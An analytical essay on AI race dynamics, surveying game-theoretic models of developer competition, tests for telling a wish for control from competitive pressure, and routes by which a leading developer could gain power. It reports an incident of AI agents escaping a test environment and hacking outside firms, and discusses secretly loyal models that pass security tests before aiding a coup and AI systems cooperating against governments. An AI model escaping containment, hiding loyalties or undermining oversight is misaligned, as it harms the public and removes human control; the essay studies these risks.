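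They also find that reaching AGI has positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk makes the expected value negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm might as well try to win.

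Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose ten equal firms are racing, and there is a 50% chance that AGI will cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 150, including any that stayed out. Even a firm that was certain to win could expect only 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150, or −25, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if the others continue, a firm that stays out can expect 0.5 × −150, or −75. Racing gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5, so it can expect −70 and is better off racing.

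This small advantage disappears if the firm's own participation adds enough risk. If the chance of catastrophe would be only 46% without the tenth firm, that firm can expect −69 by staying out and should do so. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that additional firms do make the race riskier, so a developer can't assume that its entry makes no difference.

Their model also weakens the claim that a developer achieves nothing by slowing alone. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, which is difficult, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer because firms can also spend more on safety.

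*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. It concludes that the prospect of a shared catastrophe would not restrain them, contrary to the logic of nuclear deterrence.

### What developers can see

In *Racing to Ruin*, however, a high enough risk does make two firms stop. Each firm keeps developing as long as the growth in its profits from better technology outweighs the risk. If another month of work would permanently raise profits by 4% but carried a 3% chance of a disaster that ends those profits, the firm would continue. If the chance were 5%, it would want to stop, provided its rival stopped too. When each firm can immediately see what the other is doing, neither continues past the point where the risk outweighs the growth,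 because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue alone.

If firms are slow to learn what their rivals do, a firm that stops may face months of risk and lost profit before its rival reacts, and both may race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops, they race to disaster in every equilibrium, even when both are rational.

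In a later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same economists allow firms to pause and start again (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The risk of disaster is zero while the firms' capabilities stay below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances, and it grows as the leading firm moves above that threshold. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

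The models disagree about high risk partly because they make different assumptions about what firms can observe. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues decide once and cannot react to one another. Real developers can observe and react to some of what their rivals do. They see one another's products within hours of release, but not the AI models that rivals are still training or using internally. Developers could disclose much more about these models, so they are choosing some of the secrecy that makes restraint difficult.

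Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. People who run a company might also care about everyone else, or at least about their own lives, which would make restraint easier. If they race despite high risk, good visibility and concern for other people, competition is a poor explanation.

### Whether racing serves the racer

So far, the argument has taken it for granted that a developer gains something by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is generally in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They write mainly about countries. They start from the scores that they think supporters of racing have in mind and revise them in three steps:

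| Outcome for one side | Supporters' view | After counting the risks | After doubting dominance | After counting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mutual race gets a lower score because AGI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. An AGI with the wrong goals might take over, people might misuse one that works as intended, or a country might start a war to stop its rival from building one. Technical research on making AI follow its designers' intentions would mainly reduce the risk of a takeover. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that finds a dangerous model does little good if nobody can pause development to fix it.

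They lower the score for racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. Dominating a rival might require a large lead, and a rival that was falling behind could steal the leading model, copy much of its ability by training on its answers, or sabotage the leader's data centers. Very rapid progress might produce a larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

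After those two steps, a cautious player would still race, because in the third column of scores racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the last step, which raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because the two sides could also cooperate on safety and reduce the risk of war. The result is an assurance game, as in the second table of this section. But the higher score requires the two sides to cooperate, and supporters of racing doubt that they would.

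Holding back while the rival races is still the worst outcome in every column. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country influences its rival. Racing persuades the rival that it must race too, so predicting a race can help cause one. A country that holds back can still use inspections, sanctions and other pressure to discourage the rival from racing. They favor verification to show whether each side is keeping an agreement, and enforcement to penalize violations.

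They also argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI, citing low government investment in cutting-edge AI and the many models with public weights. Their argument that racing provokes rivals is probably less useful to a single company in late 2026, because its competitors are already racing each other.

Even if racing is against everyone's interest, the developers may not know it. A developer that overestimates the benefits of winning will race because of competitive pressure it wouldn't feel if it understood the situation better. Racing for that reason would be a mistake and wouldn't show that the developer wants control.

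### Whether someone else would have done it

Another objection is that the developers put themselves in this position. The two shopkeepers who open on Sundays already had shops on that street when the competition began, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose to join the race. Developers also keep adding to the pressure they complain about. For example, Anthropic signed long-term computing contracts that make slowing down far more expensive. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google cofounder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, though no competitor forced Google to choose that number.

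Developers also have some room to slow down alone. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The company remained among the leaders afterward, so a developer can survive pausing alone, though it might not survive a year-long pause.

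The usual reply is that if these companies hadn't entered the race, others would have taken their place. In the summer of 2026, four other developers quickly reached a level that only Anthropic and OpenAI had held, which is good evidence for this. If either leader had quit that summer, someone else would have had equally capable models by autumn. The reply is much weaker for the early years, when few people were able or willing to raise money for AGI. A replacement for DeepMind might have taken years to appear, leaving more time for safety research. A developer that starts a race early is responsible for that lost time, even if someone else would have started the race eventually.

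A similar reply applies to the people in charge. If the head of a company slowed its work until it lost its customers, its investors would try to replace that person with someone faster. But this shows only that a cautious leader would struggle to keep the job. The current leader may still want control, and competition then rewards him or her for pursuing it.

Being replaceable is also a limited excuse when several people use it at once. Suppose three people are pushing a car toward a cliff, and any two are strong enough to keep it moving. Each can truthfully say that letting go alone wouldn't stop the car. But it would stop if they all let go together, so anyone who wants it to stop should be trying to get the other two to agree to let go at the same time.

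## What would distinguish a wish for control from competitive pressure

A developer might hurry or cut corners on safety because it wants to control AGI or only because it fears its rivals, so neither behavior shows which motive it has. A simple model of a race explains why and suggests what outsiders could look at instead.

### How careful a racing team will be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

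A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so the solution is a safety level that each team would choose if all the others chose it too. At that level, each team wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it gains in one way and loses in another:

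- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A rival would otherwise have had those wins, and they would have been safe with probability s. A safe win of its own is worth e more to the team than a rival's, so the gain is (ε/μ) × s × e.
- Its own AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the team wins, so the loss is ε × (1/n).

The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, or se/μ = 1/n. This gives

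s = μ/(ne),

or complete safety if the formula comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

With μ = 1, four teams and e = 1, the safety level is 0.25, so the race ends in disaster 75% of the time. To check this, suppose one team cuts its safety from 0.25 to 0.24. Its chance of winning rises from 25% to about 26%, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.25 × 1, or 0.0025. The extra danger lowers it by 0.01 × 0.25, which is also 0.0025.

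If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the four teams choose a safety level of 0.5, as do two teams with e = 1. Halving the enmity therefore has the same effect as halving the number of teams, though for different reasons. Enmity makes winning more valuable, while a team with many rivals gives up less by cutting corners, because it will probably lose, and then its own precautions won't matter.

An outsider can count the teams but can't work out their enmity from that, because nobody knows μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ were 2, four teams with e = 1 would also choose 0.5. An outsider therefore can't tell from corner-cutting alone how much a developer minds losing, let alone why. Armstrong and colleagues built the model to find out what makes a disaster more likely, so this use of it is an interpretation.

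### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when the teams know nothing. For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

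A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Teams that don't know their own strength or their rivals' lack both of these reasons to take more risks.

Later models mostly don't support the advice to keep capabilities secret. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck, so the team with the best score is more likely to win but can still lose. They find that a race between two rivals is usually safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory. Secrecy is also harmful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can react to one another.

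The last column of the table is more useful for identifying motives. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is its enmity, and the number of teams no longer matters. With a lead of 0.3, a team with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one with an enmity of 1 chooses 0.3. An outsider who could measure the lead and the precautions could therefore calculate the enmity. Nobody can measure them on a common scale, but outsiders can at least see whether a developer becomes more careful as its lead grows.

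### Why enmity is more than one motive

Knowing a developer's exact level of enmity would not show whether it wants control or is responding to competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues define enmity as "the opportunity cost of losing the race", and competitive pressure, a control motive and a denial motive can each raise that cost. Three developers, each with a different one of these reasons, could all have an enmity of 0.5, and they would then take the same precautions.

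Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team feels the same enmity toward every rival. Real developers may not, and the difference could help to tell their motives apart. Someone who wants to be in charge would mind losing to almost anyone, while someone with a denial motive would mind losing to one rival in particular. Albert Einstein's enmity, for example, was nearly all toward Germany. He had urged the United States to work on the atomic bomb, but later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

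*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three reasons an AI company might hurry: impatience, the fact that other companies bear much of the risk, and competition for a commercial prize. In Gan's main example, the first two explain less than a tenth of the hurry and competition explains the rest. But Gan sets the strength of competition so that three companies put half their computing power into research. If real companies hurry partly because their leaders want control, this method would count that wish as competition.

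### When the fight itself is the danger

In the Armstrong model, a catastrophe can happen only after somebody builds the AI. Young (2025) argues in *Who's Driving?* that the struggle to build it could cause a catastrophe before anyone succeeds, just as passengers can crash a car by fighting over the steering wheel. For example, a government might attack a rival's program because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that the program is about to succeed.

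In Young's model, companies and governments repeatedly decide whether to share their research and how much to spend on it. Each benefits from its own capability, from a common pool of knowledge and from joint security measures such as inspections. Each also suffers a loss in proportion to its rivals' capabilities. This loss doesn't depend on anyone wanting to rule, so two developers that only fear being ruled can compete for control as hard as two that want to rule.

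Young gives conditions under which developers would cooperate. Shared knowledge must grow fast enough to outweigh the fear of stronger rivals, inspections must be affordable, and punishment must be painful enough to deter cheating. The same number in the model sets both how much developers fear rivals and how much punishment hurts them, so it must be small enough for them to share knowledge but large enough to keep them from cheating. Young only sketches the proofs, so the conditions are plausible but not established. But if the fight itself is dangerous, reassuring rivals is valuable even before anyone is close to AGI, and a developer with harmless motives has a reason to make them visible.

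### What makes conduct informative

States also try to convince one another that they are harmless. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that a friendly act is credible only if a hostile state would lose something by doing it, because otherwise a hostile state would do the same thing.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this idea in a laboratory, using a game by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Each player is either benign or hostile and doesn't know which the other is. If both cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1, and the one who defects gets 1 if benign and 2 if hostile. If both defect, both get 0. A benign player is thus in an assurance game and a hostile one in a prisoner's dilemma. The game has two rounds, with different stakes.

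Suppose each player thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is benign. With these scores, cooperation in the first round can reveal who is benign if the stakes are between 40% and 67% of those in the second. If the first-round stakes are lower, hostile players also have a reason to cooperate, so that they can betray a trusting partner when more is at stake. If they are higher, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. In the laboratory, cooperation worked best at intermediate stakes, but the players remained quite uncertain about each other, and benign pairs often failed to cooperate.

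An AI company's cheap promise is therefore weak evidence of good motives, and its refusal to risk its own survival is weak evidence of bad ones. Five kinds of conduct between these extremes could be more informative:

| Test | Expected if the developer wants control | Expected if competition drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct when clearly ahead | It tries to extend its lead | It spends some of its lead on safety |
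| Response to a verifiable joint limit | It resists, unless the limit protects its lead | It supports the limit and obeys it while others do |
| Willingness to accept outside control | It keeps the final say or a way to regain it | It accepts an overseer that also binds its rivals |
| Costly acts that weaken a rival | It gives up money to hold back any strong rival | It gives up money only if it expects to earn it back |
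| Private words against public ones | It talks in private about who should be in charge | It talks in private about falling behind |

### Conduct when clearly ahead

Bad conduct by a developer that is behind is weak evidence that it wants control. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. Good conduct by a developer that is behind can also be misleading. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a country that is behind and not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so it may look careful only because it is weak.

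A leader has more choice. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leading firm races to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either that research or its rival catches up. Even a business that cares only about profit might therefore slow down when it is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the Armstrong model to two countries that can pause completely and that may think a disaster is worse than losing. If the leader is confident of winning and sufficiently afraid of a disaster, it pauses even while the other country races. When the two are almost level, fear that the other will win is more likely to make both race, so what a developer does with a lead of a few weeks is weak evidence of whether it wants control or is responding to competition.

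A leading developer may keep racing without wanting control, because it doesn't know it is ahead or honestly thinks the risk is low. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

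A developer that slows down may still want control. Someone who hopes to rule with an AI needs one that obeys, and a comfortable lead gives them time to make sure it does.

### Response to a verifiable joint limit

Gan's model shows why a company under competitive pressure might welcome a joint limit, meaning a restriction on AI development that binds all leading developers at once. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set the best pace for the companies themselves, ignoring everyone else. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A company that adopted the slower pace alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

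Competitive pressure can explain why a developer refuses to slow down alone, but not why it would refuse a limit that binds everyone. This is especially true if the race is a "trust dilemma" (also called an assurance game), as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues.

A company could have innocent reasons to refuse a limit, though. It might doubt that inspectors could detect cheating, or the limit might not cover a foreign competitor. A limit on computing power might also hurt one company far more than another that needs less of it.

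It also matters who supports the limit. A company in third place gains from almost anything that stops the first two, and a leader might gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Support is most convincing when it comes from a leader and the limit would let others catch up. The support must also be for specific terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field, but they give up little by making such a general appeal.

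### Willingness to accept outside control

A joint limit restricts what a developer may do, while outside control gives someone else the power to overrule it. A person who wants the final say would find outside control the hardest concession to make. Young's proposed consortium would be a demanding test of a developer's motive. Its core members would commit publicly to the design of each large training run before starting it and would share their models' weights with one another. A developer that feared falling behind might find this attractive because no member could easily get far ahead, but one that wanted to decide for everyone would lose its advantage.

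When a developer accepts outside control is as important as whether it does. Yoder points out that a rising state often behaves well because stronger states would punish it otherwise, so its conduct may change once it is strong. This made it hard for Americans to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China mostly cooperated, but it would have had good reason to do so even if it planned to challenge the United States later. A young AI company likewise has reason to cooperate while it depends on investors, suppliers and public goodwill. Its promise to obey an independent board is better evidence that it doesn't seek control if it can't dismiss the board later, and better still if the board has overruled it on something important and the company has complied.

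A developer with no wish to rule might still refuse an overseer. The overseer could be slow or incompetent, or a rival or an ambitious politician could gain influence over it. Sharing weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from. Yoder finds the same problem among states, where even a well-intentioned government may avoid disarming because a third country could take advantage of it. A refusal is stronger evidence of a wish to rule if the developer also rejects every alternative overseer and proposes none.

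### Costly acts that weaken a rival

Competition law has a similar problem, because a company that takes customers from a rival may be offering a better product or trying to destroy the rival. The US Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* discusses five general tests for telling these apart and notes that there is no agreement on which to use. One test is whether the conduct would make economic sense if it didn't reduce competition.

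Courts can also ask the company for its reasons. In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the larger ski company had ended a joint ticket that let skiers use both its slopes and a smaller competitor's. It could offer no efficiency reason for this, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought that strongly supported the conclusion that it wanted to harm its competitor.

These legal tests can't separate a wish for control from a wish for profit, because weakening a competitor is often profitable. An act suggests a motive other than profit only if it loses money even after counting the customers it saves. Suppose an AI company turns down an order worth $100 million a year from a rival. If selling the rival its model would have cost it $150 million in lost customers, refusing is ordinary business. If selling would have cost it only $30 million, refusing loses it $70 million, which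 needs another explanation. A developer with a denial motive would accept this loss to hold back one particular rival but would sell to another equally strong one, while a developer that wanted control would have reason to refuse both.

Unlike the ski company, AI companies that refuse to deal with a rival usually have a plausible innocent explanation. The rival could use a model's answers to train its own model, or a sale might break export rules. Yoder adds that outsiders may not know what issue an act is about. A company that refuses to deal with a Chinese developer may be worried about military use or its reputation in Washington, and have no view about who should control AGI.

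### Private words against public ones

People choose their public statements for an audience. Khrushchev later acknowledged that his boast about missiles was a bluff. Founders likewise have reasons to talk publicly about benefiting humanity, whatever their motives. Private messages and diaries are better evidence because the writer usually doesn't expect outsiders to read them. If a founder warns the public about a dangerous rival but tells colleagues that the rival is harmless and the company needs more market share, the warning was probably a sales pitch.

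What people write in private also depends on what they want from the reader, however. A founder who writes to an investor wants money, and one who writes to a cofounder may be bargaining over who gets to run the company. A founder who demands "control" from a cofounder may mean control of the company, or may only want to stop the cofounder from having it. Lawsuits make such messages public, and each side's lawyers pick the lines that help their case. A remark is more convincing if the writer risked something by making it, such as by telling a wealthy backer that nobody, including the backer, should have the final say over AGI.

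## How much control the leading developer could gain

A founder who argues in private about who should have the final say over AGI presumably expects that authority to be worth having. Founders could be motivated by control even if that expectation is wrong, but how realistic it is still matters. Well-informed people are more likely to hold a view that is consistent with the evidence, and governments have to prepare for what a leading developer could actually do.

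### How a lead of months could grow

The usual argument starts with AI that does AI research. Cotra places the turning point at "AI research parity", when an AI company's research would slow more if it lost its AI systems than if it lost all its human researchers. From then on, each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader reaches parity three months before the follower, and that parity makes research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches parity, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If parity only doubled the pace, the leader would have made six months' worth of progress. American models have led Chinese ones by slightly more than six months on average since 2023, and this has not given any American company power over China.

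Research might keep getting faster after parity, which would widen the gap further. It might instead hit a limit, such as a shortage of chips, and then the follower would catch up about three months later. The leader would have those three months to make its advantage more permanent.

Experts disagree about how quickly AI will advance technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. As for when this acceleration might start, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from an earlier estimate of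 about 15%. It warns that the new estimate might well change on further thought.

### From a better model to power

In a June 2026 essay about what the leader could do next, Cotra expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use it to find and fix security flaws that other people's AI could exploit. Auditors may need it to catch fraud, readers to filter out propaganda, and police to stop assassins who use drones. Eventually every military would depend on it too.

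As long as several companies have models of similar strength, a customer can use one company's AI to guard against another's. But if the leader's model is vastly better than the rest, no other AI can defend against it. People might then have to rely on the leader's own model for protection, as in Cotra's example of using Claude to guard against Claude.

She describes two ways a company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the government after training it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, so that police and soldiers would in effect depend on double agents. Or it could keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

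Cotra sees "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead at parity would quickly leave its competitors far behind, and she finds the weapons plausible. She gives no probability for either and says both depend on how fast AI improves once it does its own research. The company would also gain control only if its AI obeyed it, and Cotra is far from sure that it would, because training could easily give AI systems reasons to undermine human control. She considers a case in which the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries cooperate against both governments, where no company would gain control, however large its lead.

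Weapons are probably the hardest way for a company to gain control. Rendall and colleagues report fears that superintelligence could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. Either would leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countries could defeat such attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

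A developer that wanted weapons would need people to build them, unless AI could do the work alone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks AI that could sustain itself without any humans is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. If Lee is right, the developer would need thousands of suppliers and workers to build an arsenal, and some of them would probably reveal the plan. Hacking and persuasion need no factories, so the leading developer could use those much sooner.

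Income is a slower route to control. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP, and no country earns more than a quarter of it. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Annualized, that revenue would have to grow about 25-fold to reach 1% of the roughly $120 trillion world economy.

A company could influence a government with much less than a quarter of the world's income. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loop in which companies profit by replacing people with AI and use the money to shape policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more people and earn more. This can happen without anyone planning it, because managers who resist lose out to those who don't, much as in the competitive account of the race. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people in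 general to lose influence to AI systems, and the head of an AI company might lose it too. A company could therefore become very powerful without any person in it having much control.

### Ruling without other people's help

The head of a company with a superhuman model would still have employees, who could refuse orders, leak plans or go on strike. Presidents and even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants who can do the same. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways.

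One way to seize power is to replace staff with AI that obeys a single person. Davidson and colleagues worry most about armies, because robots that fully replace soldiers would also replace the people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Militaries would be cautious about this, but fear of a rival's robots could make them move too quickly. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped with the coup, and so would not be beholden to anyone.

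Hidden loyalty works differently, because the AI appears to serve everyone. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models could pass the loyalty on to the models they design. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test, then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. A few compromised systems would be enough at the start, since a whole AI workforce can descend from them. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk here, especially once AI has replaced their human staff, because no employee would be left to notice.

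The remaining danger is that a few officials or executives might have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use it to build up their power until a coup was possible.

How much control the head of a company could gain depends on whom its AI obeys. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively suggests that a privately built AGI would by default follow either the chief executive or the company's governance rules. If it followed the chief executive, one person would probably rule in practice. The company's rules might not prevent this, because the chief executive could outwit the board or collude with it, and corporate boards are not designed to govern political power.

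Most of the proposed remedies take some of this discretion away from the company. Cotra would require developers to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking both. Davidson and colleagues want audits for secret loyalties, and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If every developer had to train its models to obey the law, a company that wanted only to keep up with its rivals would lose little, but someone who hoped to rule through those models would lose nearly all the power they sought.

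Keeping several companies about equally advanced would also help, but Cotra points out that this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe.

### How likely it is

Forethought's November 2026 essay *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by an author who posts as nonplus, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes led by the head of an AI company make up about 8 percentage points of this, while heads of government play a part in most of the total. Two routes contribute the most. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, a democracy's head of government joins forces with a top AI company.

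According to nonplus, the figure for companies is lower mainly because governments can notice when a domestic company is growing too strong and step in. A president who wants to seize power, by contrast, already commands the army.

These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who sees a 50% chance of both happening would halve the figures, to about 12% overall and 4% for the company routes, then add any risk they see in cases where either assumption fails.

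The estimates are also very uncertain. They come from one person, have wide ranges, and combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The model can keep the guesses consistent with one another, but it can't correct them. Small changes in these guesses can greatly change the result. If a plot needs five steps to succeed and each has a 60% chance, the plot has an 8% chance, compared with 3% at 50% per step and 17% at 70%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step that nobody has ever attempted has a 50%, 60% or 70% chance of success.

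The limit of 25 people is also strict. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* requires only that a small group become able to severely disempower most people in a lasting way. A developer could be motivated by control without seeking even that much power. The head of a company who decides what a billion people's AI will and won't do has a great deal of control, even if courts and elections work as before.

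### Rivals close behind

So far, no developer has kept a lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

Commercial leads have been just as brief. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that Google took consumers from OpenAI, that Anthropic then overtook OpenAI in business revenue, and that OpenAI's coding product was rapidly closing the gap by late April. Business customers told Axios that they were avoiding long commitments to any one model, which is roughly the opposite of the dependence that Cotra fears.

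Models with public weights (open-weight models) have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. They are further behind in hacking, where the leader's advantage could matter soonest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months in October. A British government institute had earlier found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

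Even if other developers have the weights of an equally good model, a leader with far more chips could run many more copies of its own. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world at its announcement in July. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of hardware to run.

All these measurements also predate parity and cover only models that outsiders can test. If research became ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace, and the leader might not release the model that put it ahead. The short leads of recent years are good evidence that no company has a decisive strategic advantage now, but weak evidence that none could get one later. By then, theft might do more than open weights to shorten a lead. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage would make any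 lead short-lived.

### Whether a government could stop it

In the summer of 2026, the US government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models within about five weeks. Axios reports that the first case involved Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the second OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that fears about cyberattacks prompted both. The Trump administration did this even though it had publicly championed deregulation and resisted anything like a licensing agency for AI. A company that hoped to overpower the United States would have to expect stronger resistance.

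But in both cases the government limited access to a model, and Cotra's scenario doesn't require anyone outside the company to have access. A company that can't sell its best model can still use it to do research, and nobody outside can then study the model or defend against it. Her proposal to make companies sell whatever they use internally would instead widen outside access. Both companies kept their positions despite the interventions, with versions of Fable and GPT-5.6 ranking first and second in the world in mid-July.

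Officials also have to know that a dangerous model exists and act before their own agencies depend on it. That is easier while progress is slow. If a company went from parity to superintelligence in a few months, a government that needed half a year to pass a law would be too late, though a president could act faster.

A government that could stop a company might also be able to take over its AI. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that the president's administration would decide which values the AI follows and when models are released. That would fit nonplus's larger figure for heads of government, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that officials already want influence over more than releases. Nationalization would take control away from the company's founder without necessarily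 giving any to the public.

### What founders believe about a lead

This evidence doesn't settle what the founders expect. A founder who thinks leads will stay at seven weeks has little hope of using one to control anything, but a founder who expects research to become ten times faster might think seven weeks is enough, because it would be worth more than a year of progress at the current pace. Both could think the same rankings support their view.

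Amodei, at least, believes that the process has started. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He warns that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, but doesn't say that it would bring power to whoever is ahead. Anthropic's rivals could still read the passage as a reason to hurry.

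The critic rahulxyz advises readers to ignore such warnings altogether, arguing that the heads of these companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023 and have sped up since then. It is fair to judge them by their conduct, but they might speed up to keep customers even if they thought a lead brought no power.

A founder who accepted nonplus's estimates would also consider personal rule unlikely. An 8% chance split equally among the heads of the three leading companies is less than 3% each. That would be a poor reason to spend a career building AGI, though founders might well rate their own chances above average. The estimates would give a founder better reason to worry about governments, or to want to be on good terms with one.

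Governments can also believe that the leader in AI could gain a decisive advantage. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a rival gaining such an advantage could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the advantage was impossible.

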